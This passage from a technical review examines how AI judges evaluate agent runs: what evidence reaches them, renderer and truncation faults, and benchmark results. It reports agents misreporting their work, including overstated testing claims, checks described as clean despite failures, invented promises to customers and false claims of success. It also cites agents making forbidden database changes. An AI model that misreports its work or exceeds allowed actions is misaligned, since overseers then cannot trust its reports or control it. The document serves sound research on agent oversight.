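An evaluator can catch some of these errors by comparing what the agent claimed with what it did. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the coding-assistant company Explyt, does this with written reviews of whole runs. It has 16 Java programming scenarios, based on interviews with developers and records of real use. Another language model plays the user in each scenario, once as relaxed and once as irritable, so each agent completes 32 runs.

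A judge, GPT-5.4 in the published results, then receives the conversation with its tool calls, a list of any remaining compilation errors, the agent's diffs, its most recent commands, and the reason the run ended. It reviews the run separately on five questions:

- whether the end result suits the request;
- whether the agent followed instructions;
- whether it fell into avoidable trouble, such as loops or missing checks;
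- whether it was pleasant to work with;
- whether it used its tools well.

For each question, the judge writes a few sentences, cites evidence such as an error message, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A further step summarizes the reviews from all 32 runs and links to the places in the trajectories where problems occurred. Programmatic checks, such as running the project's tests, give a separate result.

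Podivilov and colleagues published a report on runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In one run, the agent claimed to have corrected a comparison function, but the correction was absent from the final diff. The reviews found unverifiable or overstated claims of testing in 13 of the 32 runs. In some final messages, the agent described the checks as clean although the trajectory contained explicit failures. In other cases, it reported that the work was complete without evidence that the version it had tested matched the claim. The edit tool failed in 41 of 194 calls, and some agents kept repeating failed edits because the text they wanted to replace was no longer in the file.

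These counts are rough. The reviews of how pleasant the agent was to work with found inaccurate or poorly supported status claims, a similar but broader category, in 16 of the same 32 runs. Podivilov and colleagues also haven't published a study of how well the judge agrees with people, and have only small internal comparisons. The missing correction is more certain than the totals, because anyone with the final message and the diff can confirm it. The timeout mistake is harder to catch this way, because that diff does contain a change from 30 to 60.

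### Showing, rereading and running

The simplest remedy is to show the agent the edited lines after every edit. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early interface that did this. The paper uses the term "silent operations" for ordinary shell commands for editing files, which give no immediate feedback. The interface's editor displayed the updated part of the file and used a linter, which checks code for errors without running it, to reject edits that introduced serious errors. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 SWE-bench tasks with the full interface, 15.0% without the linter, and 10.3% without the edit command. Removing the edit command also took away an easy way to change several lines at once, so the last figure doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone.

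The benefit of such tools varies among newer models. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain shell with a set of tools that included automatic error checks after edits. On SWE-bench Verified, the smallest Nemotron model solved 25.2% of tasks with the tools and 10.2% with only the shell. The largest Nemotron model did slightly worse with the tools (65.8%) than with only the shell (69.4%). Mistral Medium 3.5, from another developer, solved 68.6% with the tools and 45.4% with only the shell. Again, the two setups differed in more than feedback, and the smallest Nemotron model often failed with only the shell because it tried to call tools that weren't available.

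The tools that Fan and colleagues used also refuse an edit if the agent hasn't read the file, or if the file has changed since the agent read it. This forces the agent to reread a changed file before editing it, but not before answering a question or reporting that it has finished. Liu and colleagues tried alerting the agent when a file changed. With GLM 5.2, the agent was right in 17 of 18 tasks when it reread the file after the alert, and in 6 of 22 when it didn't. Replacing or removing the outdated text in the agent's prompt gave 40 correct answers out of 40, but this was a small test on questions about documents. The method also doesn't correct plans or summaries that the agent has already based on the old text. None of these methods would help with the timeout, because only the agent's own edit changed that file. Showing the agent the edited lines might help, if it noticed the name `DEFAULTS`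 above them.

Feedback can also cover the agent's tests. Xu and Wu told agents whether each passing check also passed on the original faulty code. With this feedback, 13.6% of runs ended without a check that could detect the bug, compared with 21.4% when agents got only a general reminder to think about their evidence. The share of bugs fixed stayed about the same, and with a second model the feedback had no detectable benefit over the reminder.

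Running the program for a realistic purpose can expose faults that tests miss. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a build tool, which assembles software from source code. The tool passed all of the agents' tests but could at first build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software revealed missing features that took about another week to add and debug.

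When a program has a visual interface, the agent can click through it and capture what appears. *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale* (Pesok, 2026) describes how Cognition's coding agent, Devin, does this. The account comes from the product's developer and gives no error rates. Devin first reads the code and writes a test plan, because earlier versions strayed into unrelated features or assumed paths through the application that didn't exist. It then starts the application, states what it expects before each action, and marks each check as passed, failed or untested. The user gets labeled screenshots and a video. According to Pesok, stating the expectation first makes Devin less likely to explain away an unexpected result.

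Pesok also describes two weaknesses. A screenshot taken too early or too late can miss a brief notification, which leaves the model unsure whether it appeared. Models sometimes run JavaScript in the browser to produce the desired state instead of clicking as a user would, so they could miss a broken button.

To catch the timeout mistake, a test plan would have to include a report that takes more than 30 seconds on a server with the live settings. An agent that believes it has changed the right line has little reason to plan this test. An evaluator that opens the running product doesn't depend on the agent's plan, but it may have the same trouble reaching the live system. Suppose the company also has a separate server that passes requests to the application and has its own 30-second limit. Even after someone changed the right line, downloads would work on every test copy but still fail for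 users.

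## How much of the agent's record the judge has to read

A judge can't open the product itself, so its verdict depends on what a developer puts in the packet. Most of that material comes from the trajectory. Here is an invented example, in which an agent handles a refund for an online shop:

| Part of the record | In the refund example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Request and final reply | The customer asks for a refund, and the agent writes that it has sent 120 euros | Whether the reply answers the request |
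| Tool calls | The agent looks up the order and issues the refund | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Tool results | The order system returns the price and the purchase date | What the agent knew when it acted |
| Stated reasoning | "The purchase is recent enough to refund" | Why the agent acted, by its own account |
| Screenshots | The order page with the label "Refunded" | What was on the screen at that moment |

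The developer can include one of these parts, several, or the whole trajectory. A shorter packet costs less to judge and is easier to search, but it may leave out the step that went wrong.

### Faults that never reach the packet

A judge cannot detect a fault that leaves its packet unchanged. Let τ be a faulty run and τ₀ a clean run that is the same except for the fault. V is the rule that decides which parts of a run go into the packet, and J is the judge. Then:

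```
If V(τ) = V(τ₀), then P(J flags τ) = P(J flags τ₀)
```

When the judge gets the same text for two runs, it is equally likely to report a problem in each. A stronger model or a better prompt doesn't change this, because neither adds the missing information. An evaluator agent doesn't have this limit, because it can look for evidence outside the trajectory.

The usual scores can credit a judge with detecting faults it had no way of seeing, because a judge that flags many runs will flag many faulty ones, whether or not it could see the faults. Mohammadi built the simulated support desk in *trajectory-judge* to measure how large this effect can be.

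### The simulated refund desk

The agent at the desk has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, check eligibility, and then either refund the authorized amount or escalate the case. It finishes by replying to the customer. The payment tool doesn't enforce the procedure, so it will issue a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility.

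Mohammadi produced 100 clean runs with a fixed script that handles every request correctly. To create each faulty run, a program made one change to a clean run and replayed it, so that the tool results matched the altered calls. There are 50 faulty runs for each of six fault types, which brings the total to 400 runs with the clean ones included.

| Fault | What the program changed | Does the reply change? | Is the refund or escalation still right? |
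|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | Yes |
| Invented argument | It asks for the policy of a product that doesn't exist | No | Yes |
| Skipped check | It refunds the full price without checking eligibility | No | Only if no fee applies |
| Ignored result | It refunds the full price although a fee applies | No | No |
| Early stop | It stops before refunding or escalating, and promises to get back to the customer | Yes | No |
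| Invented promise | It adds a false sentence to the reply, such as a promised courier | Yes | Yes |

Mohammadi compared five judges, one of which is really a programmatic check:

- eight fixed rules about the order of steps, the amounts and the sources of each argument;
- a reply-only judge, the 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, which reads the request and the final reply;
- a step-reading judge, which is the same model with the full trajectory and an instruction to check each step;
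- a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same packet and instructions as the step-reading judge;
- a majority vote over three verdicts from the step-reading judge.

The main measure is paired discrimination, written Δ:

```
Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged
```

For example, the reply-only judge flagged all 50 runs that stopped early. The program had made these from 50 clean runs, and the judge also flagged 17 of those, so Δ is 1.00 − 0.34, or +0.66. A judge that flags everything gets 0, and a perfect judge gets +1.

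### Recall without detection

| Fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-reading judge: recall | Step-reading judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Ignored result | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

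On the first four fault types, the reply-only judge had a recall of 34% to 76% but no discrimination. The recall is misleading because the judge flagged certain kinds of reply whether or not anything had gone wrong. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs that the script escalated because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Recall was highest for skipped checks and ignored results because the program could plant those two faults only where a refund was due.

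Recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, recall on these four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination was still zero.

Sorting the faults by seriousness doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the runs that ended in a wrong refund or a missed escalation, and 45% of the faulty runs that still ended correctly. These rates overstate how well it detects faults, because they were only 39 and 5 percentage points higher than the rates for the clean originals. The entire increase came from the two fault types that change the reply.

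The step-reading judge flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. Its Δ was +0.829, compared with +0.163 for the reply-only judge. Δ covers the 251 faults whose clean originals the judges also saw, so it differs slightly from the recall. The steps were necessary but not sufficient, since the smaller model read the same packet and flagged nearly everything, which gave it a Δ of −0.01.

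Voting made no measurable difference, although it took 30 seconds per run instead of 10. When the judge that read the steps missed a fault, it usually missed it all three times. The fixed rules caught every fault of four types with no false alarms, and they cost almost nothing to run. They missed every wrong tool and every invented promise because no rule covered the order of those calls or the text of the reply.

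### Promises that the judge accepted

The step-reading judge caught only 9 of 50 invented promises, even though it had the replies and all the evidence that the promises were false. The program had used four false sentences. The judge flagged the one about a voucher in all 8 runs that used it, but flagged only 1 of the 42 runs that used the other three.

In one run, the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." No tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A keyword search of the judge's explanations suggests that it usually noticed the reply. It discussed the reply in 39 of the 41 misses, and in 11 it mentioned the invented content and accepted it.

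A separate question about whether the tool results support each claim in the reply might help. Mohammadi didn't test one.

### What the judge saw and what it was asked

The reply-only and step-reading judges had different instructions as well as different packets. To separate the two, Mohammadi ran all four combinations with the same 14B model, and published predictions before starting. These are the values of Δ for the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged:

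| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Sees every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

Without the steps, neither instruction helped. (The −0.01 comes from a single pair in which the model gave different verdicts on identical text.) With the steps, the model flagged most of the faults even when told to report a problem only if the reply gave a reason to. It flagged all 100 runs with a skipped check or an ignored result, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. The last two faults don't affect the customer's money, and the model seems to have needed an explicit request to look for them.

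Neither instruction fixed the invented promises. Δ was +0.26 when the model judged the reply and +0.18 when it checked each step, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

### When only 5% of runs are faulty

If only 5% of runs were faulty, the reply-only judge's precision would be 0.09, as noted earlier, so about ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms. The step-reading judge would raise no false alarms at the rate measured, but 100 clean runs are too few to establish a rate of zero. The 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. At that rate, the result for 1,000 runs, 50 of them faulty, would be:

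```
faulty runs flagged:  0.86 × 50   ≈ 43
clean runs flagged:   0.036 × 950 ≈ 34
precision:            43 / (43 + 34) ≈ 0.56
```

Anyone who plans to block an agent's work on the strength of such a judge needs to test it on many more clean runs.

### From planted faults to real ones

The rule about identical packets holds for any judge. The numbers come from two small models on one artificial desk, with a single planted fault in each run, so they may not carry over to other settings.

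Mohammadi also used the 14B Qwen model as the agent in 60 runs. The fixed rules and a check of the outcome found 13 bad runs, all early stops. The judge that read and checked every step flagged only 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same series of tests. In the 7 runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written something that read like a resolution, which never happened in the planted faults. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that had passed. The pass and fail labels are incomplete because the rules can't detect wrong tools or invented promises.

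Real faults may also show up in the reply more often than planted ones. The planted faults kept the script's original wording, so a reply could state the correct amount after the agent had refunded a different one. When the model acted as the agent, it always reported the amount it had refunded.

### Web pages as pictures and as text

A refund run has about six short steps, but an agent that browses the web may visit dozens of pages. The judge can be shown each page as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other content. Showing the judge more of this material doesn't reliably improve its verdicts.

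In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues compared a simple judge with two earlier designs. The simple judge gets the agent's reasoning and actions, plus the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree. In NNetNav, one of the earlier designs, a language model describes how the page changed after every action, and the judge reads a summary of those changes. With the same Llama 3.3 model, the simple judge had a precision of 68% and NNetNav 53%, while recall was similar (79% and 82%). AER, the other earlier design, uses much the same material as the simple judge and had similar precision but lower recall.

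The researchers also varied what the simple judge saw of the final page, this time using GPT-4o mini:

| Final page in the packet | Precision for success | Recall for success | Recall for repeated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not included | 60.7% | 73.9% | 59.1% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 46.4% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 16.8% |

Lù and colleagues conclude that extra information can distract the judge, since precision was lower when it saw both versions of the page than when it saw the screenshot alone. The evidence on task success is thin, because the difference is only 2.4 percentage points. Recall was higher with both versions, so the F1 scores are almost equal (70.6 and 70.8). The last column, which covers whether the judge noticed that the agent had gone in circles, is stronger evidence. The judge found 59% of such runs when it saw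 no page but only 17% when it saw both versions. Perhaps the final page distracted it from the list of actions, where the repetition was visible.

### Reasoning that misleads the judge

The agent's stated reasoning can explain an odd step, but it can also lead the judge to repeat the agent's mistakes. In one example from Lù and colleagues, a user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a shop page. The agent opened an item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim in its explanation and passed the run.

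Written summaries carry a similar risk. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes a judge that picks the best of several runs from descriptions of what happened in each. In one case, the agent in the first run wrongly decided that an earlier edit had failed and started again by hand. In the second run, the agent confirmed the edit and finished. The judge chose the first run because its description sounded reasonable.

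Leaving out the agent's reasoning is not clearly better, though. In the largest test of this choice, on agents that operate smartphones, including the reasoning helped one model slightly and made no difference to another.

### Screenshots from smartphone agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 runs by four agents in 59 Android apps. Between two and four people labeled each run as a success or a failure, and any two of them agreed 88% of the time. The benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, pairs each of six judge designs with each of five models. Accuracy across the 30 combinations ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

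The best result came from a simple judge that the researchers had designed as a baseline. Its packet contains the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots, spread evenly over the run. It leaves out the agent's reasoning and the interface data, which for a phone app is a text list of the elements on the screen. With GPT-5-mini, the number of screenshots made a clear difference at first and then very little:

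| Screenshots, at most | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (the last) | 83.8% |
| 3 | 87.3% |
| 8 | 89.6% |
| 12 | 90.3% |
| 48 | 90.8% |

The image sizes also varied somewhat between these tests. Three other models gained about 2 to 5.5 points when they were given up to 48 screenshots instead of only the last one.

Raising the limit from 48 to 192 screenshots lowered accuracy to 86.7%, but the researchers kept the total number of pixels constant, so a higher limit meant smaller images. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots. In all the others, the judge saw the same screenshots under both limits, but at a quarter of the resolution under the higher one. The lower score therefore shows the effect of blurrier images and is weak evidence about the effect of more images.

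Wang and colleagues tested the other material with three full-size screenshots in the packet:

| Added to three screenshots | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| Interface data | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Agent's reasoning | 84.0% | 88.9% |
| Both | 84.3% | 90.1% |

Adding the agent's reasoning and interface data made no difference for Qwen2.5-VL. GPT-5-mini gained 1.6 points from the reasoning and 2.8 from both together, about as much as it gained from seeing eight screenshots instead of three, so text may partly make up for missing screenshots. The researchers didn't publish the same comparison with 48 screenshots, and differences of about a point could be noise. Interface data may help more in other settings. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that pursue a goal when they should stop, compared judgments based on several sets of evidence with human labels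 and used a set that included the accessibility tree at every step.

A larger packet can also waste money. One of the older designs in MobileJudgeBench sends every screenshot, marked to show where the agent tapped. With GPT-5-mini, it used about 22,000 tokens (the units of text and image data a model processes) per run and was right 90.6% of the time. The simple judge used 3,500 tokens and was right 90.8% of the time.

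The last screenshot is often not enough to judge a run. The researchers examined 48 runs that at least four of the five older designs had misjudged when using GPT-5-mini. In 12 of them, the judges had relied on the final screen and missed something the agent had completed earlier. In one example, the agent created a folder as the task required and then moved to another screen. The folder wasn't visible at the end, so the judges marked the run as a failure.

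### Runs with more than a hundred steps

The last screenshot is even less useful when a long run goes wrong in the middle. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing computer tasks with a median length of 121 steps. Each person completed two very similar tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions to create failures that look like finished work. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, colors it and exports the file without trouble.

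On AgentHorizon, a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successful runs and the accuracy on failed runs, so guessing gives 50%. A judge that saw the instruction and a list of all actions, but no screenshots, scored 57.7%. On the phone benchmark, judges with a single screenshot were right more than 80% of the time. Those runs were much shorter and many failed in obvious ways, whereas every failure in AgentHorizon is a near miss.

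A judge grading individual steps also needs to see what came later. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge scored the actions of an agent that had to heat a mug. The judge gave opening the microwave a score of 0.20 when it saw only the steps up to that action and the immediate result, but 0.76 when it saw the whole run, including the heating. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has judges mark the agent's progress at every step, and after trying several designs, its developers chose to send the entire trajectory in one request.

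For a verdict on the whole run, a developer can instead select the evidence that each question needs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judging system for web tasks that works this way. The system first writes a rubric from the task alone. A model then rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion, and the system examines only the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. If the task is to buy a blue shirt in size M, the screenshot of the size menu is used to judge the size criterion even if it appeared 80 steps before the end.

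On two sets of human-labeled runs, this system wrongly passed 1% and 8% of the failed runs. An older design that chooses one set of screenshots for the whole task passed 7% and 26% using the same model, GPT-5.2. The new system also wrongly failed about a third of the successful runs in both sets. Rosset and colleagues credit its advantage to how it handles screenshots, but the older design also had no rubric. They estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the improvement during development, so the comparison doesn't show how much the screenshot selection contributed.

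The evaluator can also choose which parts of the record to read. In AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues compared giving models the whole record at once with letting them open the stored files and screenshots as they wished. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5 improved from 68.6% to 80.9% when it could choose, and it opened only about 12 screenshots per run on average. Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. The two setups also differed in image size, because models that received everything at once saw shrunken screenshots. The program through which a model opened files also affected the results, and Qwen's score dropped to 51.2% with a different one.

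## Making sure the record reaches the judge complete

A developer can choose the right evidence for the judge and still fail to deliver it. Agent software usually stores a run as structured data, with separate fields for message text, tool calls and tool results. A program called a renderer turns these fields into the text of the packet. Programs called checkers may test the packet against a list of requirements, and a final step copies it to where the judge reads it. A fault at any of these steps can change the judge's evidence.

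### How a tool call disappears

In this invented example from a refund desk, the agent issues a refund without writing anything to the customer. The record of that step looks like this:

```json
{
  "step": 4,
  "text": "",
  "tool_calls": [
    {"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order": "A17", "amount": 120}}
  ]
}
```

A renderer that copies only the `text` field produces a blank step:

```
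Step 4 (judge this step)
Message:
```

A renderer that also reads `tool_calls` produces this:

```
Step 4 (judge this step)
Message:
Tool call: issue_refund(order="A17", amount=120)
```

Nothing in the first packet shows that a refund is missing. The packet would look the same if the agent had refunded the wrong order or done nothing.

### Fifty-three blank steps

In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a pipeline with this fault. The pipeline judged single steps from 30 runs, 14 on function-calling tasks and 16 in simulated customer service. The runs came from a benchmark that labels each step correct, neutral or incorrect. From each run, the researchers took the first tool-calling step in a stretch of incorrect ones and the nearest earlier correct tool-calling step, 60 steps in all.

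The renderer had left out every tool call. The agent had written no text in 53 of the 60 judged steps, so those steps were blank. The other seven showed the agent's text without its calls.

The packets still matched their recorded hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. The match showed that the packets had not changed since the pipeline recorded the hashes, but the calls were already missing by then.

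To measure the effect, the researchers made a second set of packets with the calls restored. Two checkers tested the material for this comparison against ten requirements, and both passed it. That result doesn't mean the checkers missed the blank steps, because the researchers already knew about the missing calls and had kept the old packets on purpose. The checkers did miss other faults, which the researchers found by reading the checkers' code and planting errors.

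### How five judges reacted to a blank step

Each judge had to decide whether a step was incorrect or counterproductive, and could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot decide". It judged every packet twice, and the researchers counted a step as flagged only if both answers were "yes". These are the results for the blank steps, when the packet ended at the judged step:

| Model | Incorrect steps flagged, of 26 | Correct steps flagged, of 27 |
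|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 19 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5 answered "cannot decide" at least once on every blank step. The other four models sometimes abstained too, but they also flagged blank steps, both correct and incorrect ones. The setups differed in prompt format, settings and how the packet reached the model, so the table doesn't show that one model is more careful than another.

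GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 22 of the 30 incorrect steps without the calls and 20 with them, so the number of flags on incorrect steps would not have exposed the fault. Its flags on the 30 correct steps fell from 23 to 7 once the calls were included. As with Mohammadi's reply-only judge, high recall on the blank steps did not show that the judge had detected anything.

Abstentions are a better warning, but only if someone looks at them. The original scoring had no category for a defective packet, so an abstention counted as no flag. Xia and colleagues recommend reporting abstentions separately from "no" and checking packets against the source record instead of relying on the judge to notice a gap.

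### A false finding about later context

The pipeline's purpose was to find out whether a judge recognizes more errors when it also sees what happened after a step. Each step therefore had a short packet, which ended at the step, and a full packet, which continued to the end of the run. The researchers measured the effect of the later context like this:

```
G = (F_E − P_E) − (F_C − P_C)
```

F is the number of steps flagged with full packets, and P is the number flagged with short ones. E stands for the incorrect steps and C for the correct ones. Subtracting the second bracket removes any general tendency to flag more steps when the packet is longer. For Claude Opus 5, the results were:

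```
calls missing:   (17 − 2) − (2 − 0)   = 13
calls restored:  (22 − 20) − (2 − 2)  = 2
```

The judge found 2 of 30 errors from the short packets, which left out later context, and 17 from the full packets. With the calls restored, it found 20 from the short packets alone. It had previously missed most of these because it couldn't see what the agent had done. Of the 17 flags with full packets, 14 were on steps that had been blank in the short packets. The full packets also lacked the calls, but their tool results probably hinted at the missing actions. From the first comparison alone, a developer might have concluded that later context was very valuable and that no one should judge a step until the run is over.

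The drop from 13 to 2 is 0.37 per run, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.53. The remaining effect of 2 could be due to chance. With the calls missing, the other four setups had values between −1 and 5, so a team using one of them would not have made the same false discovery.

### Four obligations

Xia and colleagues propose four obligations for the software that prepares a judge's input, each with a test that needs no calls to a real judge:

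| Obligation | What went wrong in this pipeline | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Required content survives rendering | The renderer dropped every tool call | Render a step that has a tool call but no text, and compare it with the record |
| Checkers cover their requirements | Both checkers accepted a tool result that had no matching call | Break each requirement on purpose |
| A failed check stops the run | Later steps accepted a packet from a failed build | Make a check fail, then try to continue |
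| The judge reads the bytes last checked | A packet changed after the last check, and nothing stopped its use | Change a packet after the last check |

The last two failures occurred in constructed tests, where a stand-in program took the judge's place and recorded what it read.

The first test should also confirm that the packet leaves out what the judge must not see, such as the benchmark's own label for the step.

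Both checkers failed the second obligation because they tested only whether every tool call had a result. They also needed to test whether every result had a call. The checkers had separate code but came from the same plan, so the second didn't catch what the first missed. One checker also compared two hashes computed from the same loaded text, so the comparison could never fail.

A hash could also match a packet that had failed a check. In one test, the builder dropped a tool call and reported an error, but still saved the packet and a hash of its defective text. Because the hash matched, the copying step continued.

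The researchers then planted 19 faults and added three controls one at a time. The first control, stopping the pipeline whenever a step or check failed, caught 11 faults. The second, checking the files again before use, caught four more, including three packets that changed after copying. The third, requiring every tool result to match a call, caught another three. The last fault was an outdated script that never ran, so there was nothing to stop. Without the controls, 14 of the other 18 faults had led the stand-in to read an altered or outdated packet. Two test runs without planted faults went through normally under all three controls.

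This test favored the controls, because the researchers knew the code when they wrote the faults and had developed the controls on the same runs. They also found that the controls would accept a packet whose line endings changed between building and copying. New checks can introduce errors. For example, simulated customers made 40 of the 311 tool calls in these runs, and a matching check that covered only the agent's calls wrongly reported the results of all 40 as unmatched.

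### How common the problem is

No one has measured how often such faults occur. Xia and colleagues examined one pipeline, which they chose after its missing calls were discovered. They plan to try their tests on others, including AgentRewardBench's.

The same omission also occurred in LangChain, an open-source library for building applications with language models. Its `get_buffer_string` function turns a conversation into text. In version 0.3, it wrote out the message text and an older field for function calls, but not the newer `tool_calls` field. CodSpeed's *Fix get_buffer_string to support modern tool_calls* (2025) reports that tool call information was missing from the output and proposes a fix. Supermodel Tools' *test_get_buffer_string_with_tool_calls_empty_content()* documents a test, later added to the library, for a message with a tool call and no text. These sources don't show that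 the fault affected a published evaluation.

A renderer's default settings can also remove evidence. Inspect Scout, a tool for analyzing agents' records, leaves out system messages unless the developer changes a setting, according to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*. These messages often contain the rules the agent is supposed to follow. An April update also changed how the tool presents a model's reasoning to the judge, according to release notes from Meridian Labs (2026). Because settings and updates can change the text, a developer who saves only the original record and the verdict may not be able to reconstruct what the judge read.

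### Records that are cut short

Many pipelines cut long records off after a fixed number of characters. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how this can block correct work. In simulated customer service, a language model, the verifier, checked each database change before the agent could make it. The verifier received the 20 most recent messages, each cut to 800 characters. If the result was still longer than 6,000 characters, it received only the last eight.

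In one run, a customer asked for a change that was allowed because the order was still pending. The verifier never saw that status because it came 950 characters into a tool result. It rejected the change five times, and the system ended the conversation. In another run, the customer had proved their identity early on, but the verifier saw only the last eight messages. It rejected the requests for lack of proof, and the agent gave up. In the retail tasks, 59.4% of tool results were longer than 800 characters. Im traced only these two rejections in detail and did not measure how many failures the cuts caused overall.

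Im also cut the input to a judge that graded the finished runs, and these cuts made little difference. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, received at most 600 characters of each tool result and about 12,000 characters of the transcript, although its prompt described the transcript as complete. When it judged 120 runs again with the full text, its verdict changed in only 8. However, this judge was very lenient. The agent had made a forbidden change in 11 of the runs, and the judge passed all 11 with the cuts and 10 without them. Im didn't test stronger judges with the cuts, so the result doesn't show that the cuts are harmless for a judge that would have used the missing evidence.

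*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges were more accurate on all three of its benchmarks when the whole prompt fit into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. This is some evidence that cutting the prompt makes judges less accurate, but longer examples may also be harder, so the cuts may not explain the whole difference.

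Researchers can overlook limits in their own code. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study based on Indian financial regulations, the judge's script originally cut questions to 600 characters, reference answers to 300 and the answers being judged to 500. The researchers had not disclosed these limits. They later removed them and added a check that every prompt fit, which all 4,128 did. Im found a similar fault in the packets for human annotators and fixed it before they started labeling. It could otherwise have caused errors in the labels used to test the judges.

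A more selective method can shorten a record without losing whole steps. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that fits records of up to 360,899 characters into 50,000. The program keeps the task and the order of the steps, replaces repeated output with a short reference, and then shortens the longest tool results. It keeps more of the steps that look like errors, and simply cuts off the text only as a last resort.

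On 73 failed runs, a GPT-5-mini judge with these packets located, to within three steps, about 83% of the failures that people had marked. An older method that makes several model calls per run located about 49%. Both figures exclude runs in which the method reported no failure. Phan and colleagues didn't give their judge the uncut records, so how the shortening affected its accuracy is unknown. They also didn't test it on successful runs, which would have shown how often it raised false alarms.

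Another option is to split the record. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes how Inspect Scout divides a long transcript into segments, has the model judge each one separately, and combines the answers. This keeps all the text, but no single judgment covers the whole run. If the agent checks a customer's eligibility in one segment and issues the refund in the next, a judge reading the second segment may wrongly conclude that the agent skipped the check.

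### Histories that the agent has summarized

On long tasks, a record may lose evidence before the renderer reads it. When an agent's history nears the limit of its context window, the surrounding software often replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. If the developer saves only the final contents of the context window, the judge gets the summary instead of the original steps.

*KVMem* (2026) points out that no model can tell two histories apart if it sees only the same summary of both. The summary "The agent refunded the order" could describe a run with an eligibility check or one without it.

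Summaries often leave out rules the agent was given. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the existing program. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries lost instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as they lost descriptions of what to build. A judge that reads only the summary could therefore approve an agent's work without knowing that the user had forbidden part of it. Salle and colleagues did not test how these omissions affect judges.

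Other kinds of compaction remove the agent's actions. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect, its evaluation framework, describes a mode that deletes older tool results and can also delete the tool calls. Deleting the calls would leave the judge with the same gaps that the faulty renderer created.

One method Salle and colleagues tested saves the full history to a file before each summary. It didn't improve the agents' scores, but it would give an evaluator the original record, as long as the renderer uses it. Inspect Scout's default setting combines the messages from before and after each compaction, while its "last" setting gives the judge only the final part.

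## Giving the evaluator tools to inspect the state the agent left

A judge can receive the complete record of a run and still miss the result, because the record shows only what the agent did and saw. Suppose a user asks an agent to raise the price of a meeting room in a spreadsheet from 40 to 45. The agent opens the file, types 45 in the right cell and reports that it has finished, but it never saves the file. Every screenshot supports the report, but the saved file still contains 40.

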